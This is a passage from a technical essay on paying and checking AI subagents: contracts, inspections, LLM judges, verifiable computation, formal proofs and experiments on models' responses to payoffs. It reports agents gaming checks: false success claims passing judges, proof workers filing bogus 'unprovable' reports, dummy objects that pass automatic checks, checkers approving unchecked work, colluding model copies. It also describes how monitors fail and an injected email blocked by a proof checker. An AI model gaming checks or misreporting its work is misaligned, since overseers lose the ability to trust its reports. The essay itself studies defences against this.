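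A router that drops the packet never gets paid, so routers in this model earn no rent. The paper's other model is closer to the billing repair, because a packet may get through even if a router handles it carelessly. Monitoring leaves the sender's payoff unchanged there too, but the proof uses contracts that fine routers when the packet is lost. The paper shows that without fines each router's expected pay exceeds its cost, but does not address whether monitoring would still leave the sender's payoff unchanged. In the billing pipeline it does, because each careful subagent's fixed charge is 0.225 whether the bonus depends on the stage or on the final result. The extra 0.0225 comes only from stopping the pipeline before wrong notes reach the coder. Routing has no such gain because a lost packet already goes no further.

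An orchestrator with a fixed budget can instead let the subagents share a pool. Feldman, in a survey of combinatorial contracts, describes a 2025 result by Goel and Hann-Caruthers for agents with separately observable outcomes. The best contracts give each agent a weight and divide the whole budget, in proportion to the weights, among the successful agents with the highest weights. With equal weights, a pool of about 0.455 is enough for the searcher and the coder. They split it if both pass, and if only one passes, it gets the whole pool. Expected pay is still 0.45, but the orchestrator never owes more than about 0.455, compared with 0.5 under separate bonuses. The drawback is that a subagent that passes earns twice as much if its partner fails, so it has a reason not to help.

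### Dividing a limited number of inspections

Stage checks usually use resources, and the orchestrator may not have enough to run all of them. Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, consider a principal who has a separate contract with each of many agents but only *B* inspectors. Each agent chooses how hard to work and whether to take a costly safety step. An inspection shows only whether the agent took the step. The principal pays each agent a share of the value it produces, but an agent that skipped the step gets nothing if an inspector catches it or if the omission causes visible harm.

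Without inspections, sometimes no share of the value is large enough to make the coder do a check. Suppose a security check takes 0.05 of effort, in the same units as value, and the coder's best work is worth 0.9 on average. If skipping the check causes visible trouble less than 0.05 / 0.9, or about 5.6%, of the time, the coder will skip it even if it keeps all the value.

For each agent, Fallah and Jordan calculate how much the principal can earn if it inspects that agent with at most a given probability. Dividing the inspectors among the agents then becomes a version of the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Each item is an inspection probability for one agent. Its weight is that probability, and its value is what the principal earns. The principal must pick one item per agent, with a total weight of at most *B*.

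Their algorithm uses dynamic programming, the same technique that finds near-optimal teams when each subagent's contribution is fixed. It first gives each agent the lowest inspection probability at which some contract can get it to take the safety step, then divides the remaining budget into small portions. Next, it fills in a table with the most the principal can earn from the agents considered so far, for each number of portions. It then traces back through the table to find each agent's inspection probability.

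With *m* agents, *n* effort levels and an allowed error of ε, the running time grows in proportion to (mn + m³B/ε²) log n. To turn the probabilities into a schedule, the principal lays them end to end as segments on a line and gives each inspector one unit of the line. If an agent's segment crosses from one inspector's unit into the next, the later inspector visits that agent only when the earlier one is busy with someone else.

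An orchestrator may treat identical agents differently, because the first few inspections of an agent can be worth little until there are enough of them to make a better contract worth offering. Suppose two identical coders each work on repairs worth 0.5 instead of 1, and the orchestrator has time to read one log in ten.

- If it pays nothing and accepts careless work, each repair leaves it 0.25.
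- If it reads 10% of each coder's logs and pays for careful work, it also keeps 0.25 per repair, so the inspections gain it nothing.
- If it reads 20% of one coder's logs and none of the other's, a bonus of 0.2 gets careful work from the first, and the orchestrator keeps 0.27 on that coder's repairs and 0.25 on the other's.

It should therefore concentrate its inspections on one coder. If it has enough time to read half of all the logs, it should divide them equally between the two, because beyond that point each extra inspection saves less than the one before.

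Fallah and Jordan also prove that if agents are identical except that half cost more to inspect, then with enough agents the principal never inspects the expensive half. Those agents also get higher pay, since pay has to give them the incentive that inspection would have given. So a seller's agent could gain by producing logs that are long and hard to read.

In *Optimal Incentive Contract with Endogenous Monitoring Technology*, Li and Yang (2018) let the principal choose how finely to sort performance data into ratings, where more informative ratings cost more. As that cost rises, a firm should switch from rating individuals to rating the group. When one agent has several tasks, the firm should spend more on assessing the tasks the agent is more inclined to shirk. If a coding subagent writes fixes willingly but tends to skip the tests, the orchestrator should focus its checking on the tests.

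### Paying subagents to agree

The orchestrator may be unable to judge a stage at all, for instance when only someone who has read the documentation can tell whether the notes are right. It can then compare the reports of subagents that worked on related questions. Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026), in *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, set out a model of this. Each agent's task is a point on a line, and the answer at each point is either A or B. An agent that pays the cost *c* learns the answer at its own point. Nearby points tend to have the same answer, and two points at distance *d* agree with probability

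½ + ½e^(−λd),

where λ measures how often the answer changes along the line. The principal knows the answer at one end.

Suppose the principal pays an agent *w* when its report matches that of a neighbor known to be working. A shirker's report is a guess, which matches half the time. The agent works if

½(1 + e^(−λd))w − c ≥ ½w, that is, w ≥ 2c·e^(λd).

The expected payment is c(1 + e^(λd)), which is 2c even at a distance of zero, where a working agent always matches. A searcher with a cost of 0.1 therefore gets at least 0.2, because it could have collected half of that by guessing. If neighboring answers agree only 80% of the time, the bonus rises to 0.333 and the expected payment to 0.267.

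The factor of two depends on how well a subagent that skips the work can guess. With ten equally likely answers and a perfect check, a bonus of 0.111 is enough, so the orchestrator should ask for specifics, such as the name of the changed function, instead of a yes or no. But a language model can often guess better than chance using what it learned in training. If a searcher that reads nothing is right 80% of the time, the bonus has to be 0.5.

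Ichihashi and colleagues require that every agent choose to work without having to trust that the others will. The cheapest way to do this is a chain. The principal checks the agent nearest to what it knows, that agent's report becomes trustworthy and is used to check the next agent, and so on. Suppose two agents sit at equal steps along a line from what the principal knows, and neighbors agree 80% of the time. The chain costs 0.267 per agent, or 0.533 in total. If the principal checked both agents itself, the farther one would match what the principal knows only 68% of the time when working, and would cost 0.378.

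Letting the searchers check each other would cost even less, but it would bring back mutual shirking. If the nearer searcher got its bonus only when its report matched both the principal's knowledge and the other searcher's report, its expected pay would fall to 0.213. The chain avoids mutual shirking by leaving some useful information unused.

The chain works best when the tasks overlap, but overlapping work is worth less. In the model, the principal has to act on every point of the line and uses the nearest answer it has, so it wants the agents spread out. With four agents and no incentive problem, the best spacing is about 0.22 of the line. With λ = 1 and a cost of 0.1 per agent, the principal reduces this to about 0.16 and leaves the far end poorly covered. At the extreme, all the agents repeat what the principal already knows, so their work is as easy as possible to check but worthless.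 An orchestrator faces the same trade-off when deciding whether to give two searchers the same pages.

Ichihashi and colleagues show that secrecy can almost remove the conflict. The principal usually gives the agents different tasks but occasionally gives two of them the same one without telling them, and promises a large bonus if their reports on it match. Each agent has to work in case its task is a duplicate. As duplicates become rarer and bonuses larger, the expected payment approaches 2c per agent and the loss from overlap approaches zero. With two searchers and a duplicate 2% of the time, the bonus would be about 20. Like rare inspections with very large payments, this scheme suits an orchestrator that rewards agents with points better than one that pays money. Subagents in separate conversations do not see each other's assignments, so keeping the duplicates secret takes almost no extra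 work.

The model leaves out collusion, and the paper notes that an agent able to make side payments could bribe its checker. Copies of one AI model can defeat a check without communicating. If two of them skip the reading and answer from the same memory, their reports will often match, and a scheme in which they check each other would reward both.

### Paying the checker

A chain of checks needs to start from information the orchestrator has without relying on subagents. Otherwise, the checker is just another subagent whose effort is hidden. If it gets the same reward whatever it reports, it can accept everything without looking. A tester that runs only the quick tests is already accepting some of the work without checking it.

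Suppose a checker can find out for certain whether a repair works by spending 0.02 of effort, and that otherwise this becomes known only after release, too late to stop a bad repair. The coder is careful, so 90% of repairs work. Without making the effort, the checker could accept everything and be right 90% of the time, or reject everything and be right 10% of the time. To make an honest check at least as attractive as either, the orchestrator has to pay 0.2 for rejecting a faulty repair and about 0.022 for accepting a good one. The expected payment is 0.04, again twice the effort. Together with the coder's 0.225, the orchestrator spends 0.265 to get careful work that adds 0.4.

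A better coder makes the checker harder to motivate. If 99% of repairs worked, the payment for catching a fault would have to rise from 0.2 to 2. The average payment would stay at 0.04, but most of it would come from rare, large payments.

When the orchestrator never learns whether a repair was correct, it can mix in test cases whose answers it knows, some with planted errors and some already verified. Suppose a tenth of the repairs sent to the checker are test cases, and half of those are faulty. Paying 0.4 for each correct verdict on a test case then makes honest checking worthwhile, at an average cost of 0.04 per repair. Ichihashi and colleagues point to earlier economic work on the same idea, including Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), in which a contract occasionally has some agents act against the principal's immediate interest to help reveal who is doing the job.

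Planted errors have to look like real ones, because a checker that recognizes them can check only those carefully and accept the rest. The orchestrator also has to keep the planted errors out of the finished product.

An unreliable checker raises the bonus the coder needs, as did the quick tests that sometimes passed bad repairs. If the checker accepts a good repair with probability *g* and a bad one with probability *h*, the bonus has to be 0.25 / (*g* − *h*). When *g* − *h*, known as the Youden index, reaches zero, no bonus gets the coder to work.

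### How often model judges accept bad work

Many pipelines use a language model as the checker, or judge. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring how often a judge accepts the worker's own errors, because overall accuracy can hide a high rate of accepted errors. For example, 90% of careful repairs are correct, so a judge that accepts all of them is 90% accurate but catches no errors.

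Judges tend to err toward acceptance. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, 60% to 65% of the three best judges' errors were wrong answers they had accepted. Larger models make similar mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) includes an example in which a coding agent was required to combine its similar tests. GPT-5.4 found some combined tests, overlooked the repetitive ones that remained, and passed the work.

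False claims of success are particularly hard for judges to detect. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether five models could tell real successes from runs in which an agent wrongly claimed success on simulated customer-service tasks. Scores measured the chance that a judge ranks a random real success above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. No combination of model and prompt scored above 0.65, even when the judge had the full task specification. The judges included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3-mini, which are well behind the models of late 2026.

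Newer judges still accept faulty patches from strong coders. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash judge patches that 35 coding agents had written for 250 real bug reports. The judges could read the report and the patch but could not run anything, and Li compared their verdicts with the projects' tests. The more capable the agent, the more often the judges accepted patches that failed the tests, even after allowing for task difficulty. In a follow-up with eight versions of a different coding system, the rank correlation between capability and false acceptance was 0.94. An orchestrator that upgrades its coder but keeps the same judge may therefore end up with a weaker check.

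Correcting for the judge's known error rates did not solve this. Li measured each judge's errors on an older version of an agent and used them to adjust the judge's verdicts on the newer version. The average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The adjustment divides by the Youden index, so if a judge has an index of 0.5 and favors the new version's patches by 3 points for reasons unrelated to whether they work, the corrected figure is off by 6 points. The size of the increase is uncertain because the calculation broke down in about a quarter of the resamples Li used to measure its precision. Li recommends checking a sample of the current outputs directly.

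Li also showed the judges the agent's closing message in some randomly chosen cases. The message had no detectable effect on how often they accepted failed patches, so hiding a confident summary from judges may not help much.

A judge that notices problems doesn't help if nothing acts on its findings. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) compared the automatic quality gate on a company's food-ordering agent with a full human review. The gate caught 2 of 9 recurring problems in one batch and none of 23 defects in another. Yet in a set of 220 conversations, the system's model judge had noted a suspected bug in 125. The scoring form had no category for problems such as a wrong shopping cart or an order placed without confirmation, so the judge filed nearly all of these under "brand voice". The gate also didn't use the judge's scores. It blocked a conversation only if the agent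 crashed or failed a fixed test.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding judges helps only as far as their mistakes differ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models on 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas independent judges with the same accuracy would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. With *k* judges and an average correlation φ, a panel is worth about

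k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes, which gives 2.18 for the nine. As *k* grows, this approaches 1/φ, so no number of judges this similar would be worth more than about 2.6 independent ones.

Using judges from different providers does not reliably prevent shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. In up to 28% of its comparisons, one system looked significantly better than another only because the analysis counted each judge's vote as separate evidence. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and another kind of model used for the same job, and the errors persisted with each provider's more expensive models. It did not establish whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human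 raters who supplied the correct answers.

These figures suggest that adding a second model is not a full substitute for using a more diligent one. If the coder and its checker both misread an outdated page, the checker's agreement adds nothing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* advises giving the checker evidence that the worker did not use. In the billing repair, the checker would run the failing case instead of rereading the searcher's notes. For some outputs, the subagent can supply a proof that a simple program verifies, so no checker model is needed.

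### Corrections that hide a decline

An orchestrator that finds a bad repair will often fix it, or have another subagent fix it, and move on. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking, because the corrected results hide how well the agent performs on its own. If an agent succeeds on a share *s* of tasks and a corrector fixes a share *r* of its failures, the delivered success rate is s + (1 − s)r. In Azevedo's example, an agent with a success rate of 0.667 and a corrector that fixes 70% of failures together deliver 0.9, which is 35% higher than the agent's own rate.

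Suppose the orchestrator quietly fixes 80% of the coder's failed repairs. When the coder works carefully, 90% of its own repairs work, and so do 98% of the delivered repairs. If it shirks, its own success rate falls to 50%, but the delivered rate falls only to 90%. A developer who watches only the delivered rate might attribute the drop to harder bugs.

Masking also weakens the coder's incentives if its bonus depends on the delivered result. Careful work then raises the chance of a bonus by 0.08 instead of 0.4, so the bonus would have to be 1.25 to motivate careful work, which is more than a successful repair is worth.

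Meanwhile, the corrector has more to do. Azevedo derives the smallest share of outputs the corrector must review to reach a target success rate *p*, which is (p − s) / ((1 − s)r). For a target of 90%, the careful coder needs no review, while the careless one needs every repair reviewed. The orchestrator can therefore slip from making occasional fixes to checking everything while the delivered success rate stays on target. Azevedo's evidence comes from mathematical models and simulated workflows, so it is an open question how often this happens in deployed systems.

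The remedy is to judge each subagent by its first output, recorded before anyone changes it. This also applies when subagents correct one another. If a coder notices the searcher's misreading and silently works around it, the repair improves but the searcher looks reliable. The orchestrator should therefore check the searcher's notes before the coder sees them, or reward the coder for reporting the mistake.

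## Outputs that can be proved correct

A language model that checks a repair can make the same mistakes as the coder or skip the check. For some results, the orchestrator does not need the model's judgment. It can have two subagents compute the same thing and recompute only the step where they first disagree, pay a subagent by a formula under which the true answer earns the most, or require a proof that a simple program can check.

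### Recomputing one disputed step

Suppose the company wants to recalculate a year's invoices with a fixed program of about a million steps. The orchestrator cannot afford to run the program, so it gives the job to two subagents from different firms. If their answers match, it accepts them. If not, it acts as a referee:

1. It asks each subagent for a hash of the program's state at the halfway point. A hash is a short code that serves as a fingerprint, because nobody can feasibly find two different sets of data with the same one.
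2. If the two hashes match, the first disagreement lies in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The orchestrator asks about the middle of that half, and so on.
3. After 20 rounds, a single step remains. The subagents agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it.
4. The orchestrator collects the data for that step, checks them against the agreed hash, and runs the step itself. Any subagent whose result differs was wrong.

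In refereed delegation, a client gives the same computation to more than one server. If their answers differ, the client repeatedly halves the disputed part of the computation until it is small enough to check directly. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013), in *Refereed delegation of computation*, proved that the client gets the right answer as long as one server is honest, and that the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length. *opML* (2024) applies the same halving procedure to machine learning. *Refereed Learning* (2025) reports that one of the 2013 protocols is used commercially to keep competing parties truthful.

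*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the search to neural networks, whose states can fill many gigabytes. In a dispute over a training run, the referee compares hashes of the providers' saved checkpoints to find the first stretch where they differ. Both providers rerun that stretch with more frequent checkpoints, and the process repeats until it reaches one training step. With 20 checkpoints per level, the providers rerun less than 6% of the training. The referee then finds the first operator within that step, such as a matrix multiplication, for which the providers had the same inputs but got different outputs. Recomputing that operator takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

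Honest providers can also disagree, because computers round numbers and the rounding depends on the order of additions. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote a library that makes every chip add in the same order. The library made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model take 98% longer to answer, so two providers together do about four times the work of one ordinary run.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) instead accepts differences within the rounding error measured for each operator on several kinds of chip. One provider runs the model, and the result becomes final unless a challenger reruns it and objects within a set time. The method added 0.3% to the response time of Qwen3-8B. The team's attempts to get a changed answer accepted all failed under the measured limits, but up to 2.4% succeeded under looser limits derived from worst-case rounding. The model's weights must be public, or at least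 available to the challengers.

The low overhead depends on somebody checking. In *TAO*, the provider posts a deposit, which it loses if a challenge or a random audit exposes cheating. To deter cheating that has a 5% chance of detection, the penalty must exceed about 20 times what the provider saves. A coder that saves 0.1 by running a weaker model would have to risk more than 2, so the buyer needs a deposit in advance, because withholding a payment of 0.25 is too small a penalty. The checkers can also shirk. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes verifiers that approve everything without checking because most providers are honest, even though verification in its scheme takes only about 1% of the computing that the original answer took.

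Kong, Peikert and colleagues (2019), in *Outsourcing Computation*, drop the assumption that one side is honest and suppose that both want money and find computing costly. If two subagents are paid for agreeing, they can both send the same made-up answer. To prevent this, the orchestrator offers a large prize to a subagent that tells the truth when the other does not. Suppose the invoice calculation costs each subagent 0.1. The orchestrator pays each 0.12 if the answers match. If they differ, it runs the search and pays 1 to the winner and nothing to the loser. Two subagents that plan to send the same invented answer would get 0.12 each, but either could do the calculation instead, win the dispute and keep 0.9 after the cost of computing. Kong and colleagues prove that honest computation is the only equilibrium, so the orchestrator never has to run the search or pay the prize. The scheme fails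 if the subagents can bind themselves to share the prize.

In Arun and colleagues' protocol, the referee can accept a wrong answer if every provider is dishonest. All these schemes also require a fixed program with one right output. Two coders can write different repairs that both work, so the first difference between the repairs doesn't show that either is wrong. Two testers that run the same test suite suit these schemes better, because the orchestrator can rerun just one test on which they disagree.

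### Paying the most for the true answer

*Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) avoids the second subagent that refereed delegation needs by using a payment rule that makes the truth a single subagent's most profitable answer.

Suppose the billing service has ten on/off settings, and the orchestrator wants to know how many of the 1,024 combinations trigger the fault. A subagent can test them all, but the orchestrator has the resources to test only one.

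1. The subagent reports a number. Let *p* be that number divided by 1,024.
2. The orchestrator picks one combination at random and tries it.
3. If the fault appears, it pays 2 − 2(1 − p)². If not, it pays 2 − 2p².

Suppose the true number is 256, so that a random combination triggers the fault a quarter of the time.

| Number reported | Pay if the fault appears | Pay if it does not | Average pay |
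| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 256 (true) | 0.875 | 1.875 | 1.625 |
| 512 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

If the subagent reports *p* and the true share is *q*, its average pay falls short of the maximum by 2(p − q)², so reporting the true share earns the most on average. Rules with this property are called proper scoring rules, and economists and forecasters use them to get honest probabilities from experts. Azar and Micali recognized that a hard counting problem is also a question about a probability. Their rule covers counting the solutions of any logical formula, a problem with no known fast algorithm. The orchestrator relies on the subagent's self-interest and never verifies the count.

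The weak point of rational proofs is that a wrong answer can lower the subagent's reward very little. A subagent that reports 257 instead of 256 loses about two millionths in reward. With twenty settings, an error of one would lose about two trillionths. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (2018) studies lazy provers, which give the right answer only if it pays noticeably better than a wrong one. Kong and colleagues point out that this line of work also leaves computing effort out of the incentives.

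The subagent must gain enough to cover that cost. Suppose it thinks, before testing, that the number is equally likely to be 256 or 768. Reporting 512 without testing earns 1.5 on average, and testing earns 1.625, so it will test if testing costs 0.1. But the orchestrator pays 1.625 for work that cost 0.1. Cutting every payment by a fifth would leave a gain of exactly 0.1, and the payment would still average 1.3. An orchestrator that awards points instead of money can ignore this expense.

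The orchestrator could estimate the share to within about 4 percentage points by trying 100 combinations itself, so it needs the subagent only for greater precision. But a subagent that stops at that accuracy loses less than 0.004 on average.

### Proofs that a computation took place

A proof can be trusted even if the subagent would gain by lying. One kind is a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain the usual construction in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The provider commits to the model's weights by publishing a short fingerprint of them, then rewrites the computation as equations between whole numbers, which are mostly long sums of products. The verifier checks each sum by sending random challenges. Each answer halves the number of terms left to check, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds. A false total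 would almost certainly lead to an inconsistent answer. For functions that are awkward to write as sums, the provider proves that each input and output appears in an agreed table. The proof can also hide the weights.

Anyone can check such a proof in seconds or less, but producing it is slow. The system zkLLM took nearly 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed one 2,048-token input. Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, partly because it ran on a faster chip, and it does not hide the weights. The fastest entry in Xia and colleagues' survey is a vendor's figure of 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model. According to Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026), the most efficient earlier system he knows of takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read its input.

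Proving only a random sample costs less. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, have the provider commit to every intermediate value of the network. The verifier picks one output at random and checks it against the values that feed into it, then picks one of those and repeats the check, back to the input. The team compared this with zkLLM on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2:

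| | Full proof (zkLLM) | Random path |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Provider's extra time | 388 seconds | About 6 milliseconds |
| Size of the proof | 183 kB | About 3.4 MB |
| Time to check | 2.4 seconds | 12 milliseconds |
| Errors it exposes | Any wrong step | A substitute model that behaves very differently |

The weaker guarantee rests on experiments in which the team tried to forge convincing intermediate values and failed. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) likewise lets the provider choose how much of the computation to prove. Song's system proves random samples of what a production server actually ran. At its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation requires 2,073 samples instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much proving.

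These proofs would settle which model a seller ran, which the audits described earlier could only estimate. They do not show that the model worked carefully, and Song explicitly excludes the case of a model that shortens its own reasoning. A coder could prove that the advertised model wrote every word of its report, including a false claim that it had run the tests. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) note that existing proofs cover a single run of the model and leave out its tool calls, so a dishonest provider could also invent the test results that the model reads.

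### Proofs that a result is right

A subagent can also prove something about the result itself, and then its effort and its choice of model matter much less. It writes the claim and its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program checks every step.

*LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns mathematics research papers into Lean proofs. One subagent splits the paper's argument into small statements, another compares the main formal statements with the theorems the researchers want proved, many workers prove one statement each, and a repairer fixes statements that turn out to be wrong. No subagent judges its own work. A worker's proof enters the shared file only if it passes fixed automatic checks, and the worker cannot change the statement it has to prove. In the first of three runs, 44 of 58 workers produced proofs that passed. Overall,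 the system proved 258 lemmas and theorems, including all seven target theorems, for about $1,070 in model use. It also found a gap in one of the published proofs.

An earlier version shows how subagents exploit gaps in the checks. Workers could report a statement as impossible to prove if they estimated that its proof would exceed a set number of lines. They began filing these reports instead of proofs, citing length rather than any real defect. That version ran for about twelve days and proved none of its four targets. In the new version, a worker may give up only if it can point to a concrete fault, such as a counterexample, and all 16 reports in the next run did so. The new version also let the repairer read the original paper, so the stricter rule on giving up was not the only cause of the improvement.

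Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi apply the idea to actions. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), two parties write down formally what must hold throughout a job. The agent works inside a sealed program called the Airlock and has to attach a proof to each tool call. The Airlock works out what the agent must prove, checks the proof, and performs the call only if the proof is valid. Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with a travel agency's agent that books a trip for a family:

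- Total spending must stay within 2,000 euros, every hotel must have a rating of at least 7 out of 10, and the passport may go only to the consulate.
- The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. The hotel has no rating, so no valid proof exists and nothing happens. It then gets a rating of 5, and asking again returns the same 5.
- An email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock blocks the call.
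- The agent claims its fee of 300 euros while the visa is still pending, and the Airlock refuses. Once the agent can prove that it has the bookings and the visa, the Airlock releases the fee without asking the family.

The last step fixes the contract that paid the coder for saying that the repair worked. The agent can't earn a fee just by claiming success, and the client can't withhold a fee the agent has earned. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints hold for any agent, even a malicious one, provided that the checker, the Airlock's software and the formal descriptions of the tools are correct.

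Writing formal statements and proofs by hand has long been expensive, but Ciliberto and colleagues argue that AI is now removing that cost.

### The statement and the task

A proof establishes only the stated property. If a subagent proves that a program never crashes with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size, the program may still crash on larger inputs or do the wrong job. In the billing repair, a coder might prove that every invoice total equals the sum of its lines, but a program that produced only empty invoices would also satisfy this.

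Such slips occurred in *LeanMarathon* without any intent to cheat. Lean assigns the value 0 to an infinite sum that has no finite value, so one formal theorem that put an upper bound on an infinite sum held even where the intended theorem made no sense. The pipeline caught this and added the missing condition. It did worse on a recent result that relies on number theory missing from Lean's library. The subagents replaced the missing objects with dummy ones, and their work passed every automatic check while proving nothing about the real objects. The run stalled because later steps needed the real ones.

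Somebody therefore has to compare the statement with the task. In *LeanMarathon*, a language model does this, with the failings of any model judge, but it compares only seven theorem statements with the originals, while the program checks the hundreds of proofs. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest reviewed templates for common terms such as budgets, so that the parties don't have to write each statement from scratch.

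Much delegated work cannot be stated formally. For example, nobody can write a formula for whether the searcher's notes include everything the coder needs, or whether a hotel suits a family. In the travel contract, the parties appoint a fixed model with a fixed prompt to rate hotels from photos and reviews, and its rating counts as the truth. An agency that learned which photos the model rates highly could meet the requirement with a poor hotel.

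The coder still earns its rent even when the statement and the check are perfect, because a careless coder gets the repair right half the time and a valid proof of a lucky repair passes the check like any other. The bonus must still be 0.25, and the rent is still 0.125 before the cost of writing the proof. If the proof costs the coder 0.05 whether or not it was careful, the gain from being careful does not change, so the same bonus is enough. The cost of the proof comes out of the rent, which leaves the coder with 0.075, and the orchestrator still gets 0.675.

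Requiring proof of a stricter statement lowers the rent if careless work seldom satisfies that statement. Suppose the proof must cover every possible invoice instead of only those in the test suite, and 90% of careful repairs meet this standard but only 20% of careless ones do. Leaving aside the cost of the proof, a bonus of 0.143 is then enough, and the rent falls to 0.029. The rent is close to zero when a careless subagent has almost no chance of being right, as with the million-step invoice calculation.

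A proof checker is also reliable enough for the earlier strategy of requesting careless attempts until one passes. *LeanMarathon* works similarly, discarding failed proofs and sending another worker.

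## How language models respond to incentives in experiments

Every bonus for the billing repair relies on the assumption that the coder shirks at 0.24 and works carefully at 0.26. Only experiments can show whether a language model's effort depends on its payoff in this way, because a test or a proof can show only whether the repair is right.

### A costly query that helps another agent

Malenfant turned Holmström's team problem, in which a member puts in all of its own effort but gets only part of the benefit, into a game that language models play in text. Two agents each have a case with four options. Each option has a visible value, but one is unsafe, and the agent has to pick the most valuable safe option. Only the other agent can look up which one is unsafe. In the standard version, the unsafe option always has the highest visible value, so an agent that hears nothing from the other tends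 to pick it.

The game has three steps:

1. Each agent either answers an easy question about the visible values, which earns it 0.35, or pays 0.10 to look up the unsafe option in the other agent's case.
2. An agent that made the query can post an anonymous note naming the unsafe option.
3. Each agent reads the notes and picks an option. A correct pick earns 0.15, and if both agents are correct, each earns another 0.50.

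An agent that does its part correctly earns the following:

| | Partner queries | Partner answers the easy question |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Agent queries | 0.55 | −0.10 |
| Agent answers the easy question | 0.50 | 0.35 |

This is the mutual shirking problem from the two-stage repair. If both agents query, neither gains by switching alone. The same is true if neither queries, though that outcome is worse. An agent should query only if it thinks its partner is at least 90% likely to query too.

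### Which models follow their payoffs

To remove the uncertainty about the partner, Malenfant replaced it with a script that always queried and passed on what it found. The model's own choice then decided whether the team succeeded. Malenfant set the model's private payoff as its objective and varied both the query's cost *k* and the model's share α of the team reward. The team reward is worth 1 in total, so querying earns the model α − k, while the easy question earns it 0.35. A self-interested agent should therefore query whenever

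α > 0.35 + k.

The boundary is a share of 0.45 at the standard cost of 0.10 and 0.55 at a cost of 0.20. At the higher cost, an agent with an equal share of 0.5 should therefore stop querying, even though the team would still gain from the query.

Malenfant ran this test on five models: Muse Spark 1.1, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Ultra, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Each model made 45 decisions for each of 67 combinations of share and cost. Each also answered questions about which action paid more and got at least 99.7% of them right.

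| | Queries in all unprofitable cases | Queries when 0.05 below the boundary | Queries on the boundary | Queries when 0.05 above | Mean error of the switching point |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 68.9% | 100% | 0.013 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% | 0.024 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3% | 14.8% | 100% | 100% | 0.030 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2% | 66.9% | 79.3% | 99.3% | No switch |
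| Fable 5 | 97.9% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% | No switch |

Sol and Nemotron behaved almost exactly as contract theory assumes. The mean errors differ mostly because the models handled ties differently. The shares tested on either side of each boundary were 0.05 from it, so a model that followed its payoff perfectly and always broke ties the same way would show an error of 0.025.

Opus matched the theory only close to the boundary. It rarely queried when querying would have reduced its payoff by 0.05, but it queried about two thirds of the time when it received no share of the team reward. Unlike a self-interested agent, it was more willing to make a large sacrifice than a small one.

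Fable almost always queried, regardless of what it earned. Just below the boundary, it typically wrote that the easy question paid 0.05 more and then declined the extra money. One answer read, "I will not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain." A model's stated reasons may not be what drives its choice, but Fable's correct answers about the payoffs show that it understood them. Malenfant also describes a 2023 study by Phelps and Ranson in which models did a shopping task with competing goals. In that study, earlier alignment training could override the immediate user's preference.

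Malenfant's game may bring out this behavior more than ordinary work does. The costly action in the game protects another agent from an option labeled unsafe, and the prompt included a request for a brief rationale with a check on safety or format. A coder deciding whether to run one more slow test does not face such an obvious choice between its own gain and someone else's safety.

All five models queried at least 99.4% of the time when the incentives favored querying. Whenever models departed from the theory, they worked for less than it predicts they need. If this held for the coder, a bonus of just over 0.25 would be enough to get each of these models to work carefully, and some would do so for less.

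### Two models that depend on each other

In the full game, a second agent replaces the script, so each agent has to guess what its partner will do. The table shows the share of agents that queried when the team reward stayed at its standard value.

| Cost of a query | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 98.9% | 77.8% | 70.0% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 90.0% | 53.3% | 45.6% | 13.3% |
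| Muse Spark 1.1 | 76.7% | 47.8% | 53.3% | 7.8% | 3.3% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 48.9% | 38.9% | 31.1% | 20.0% | 24.4% |
| Fable 5 | 55.6% | 26.7% | 1.1% | 1.1% | 0% |

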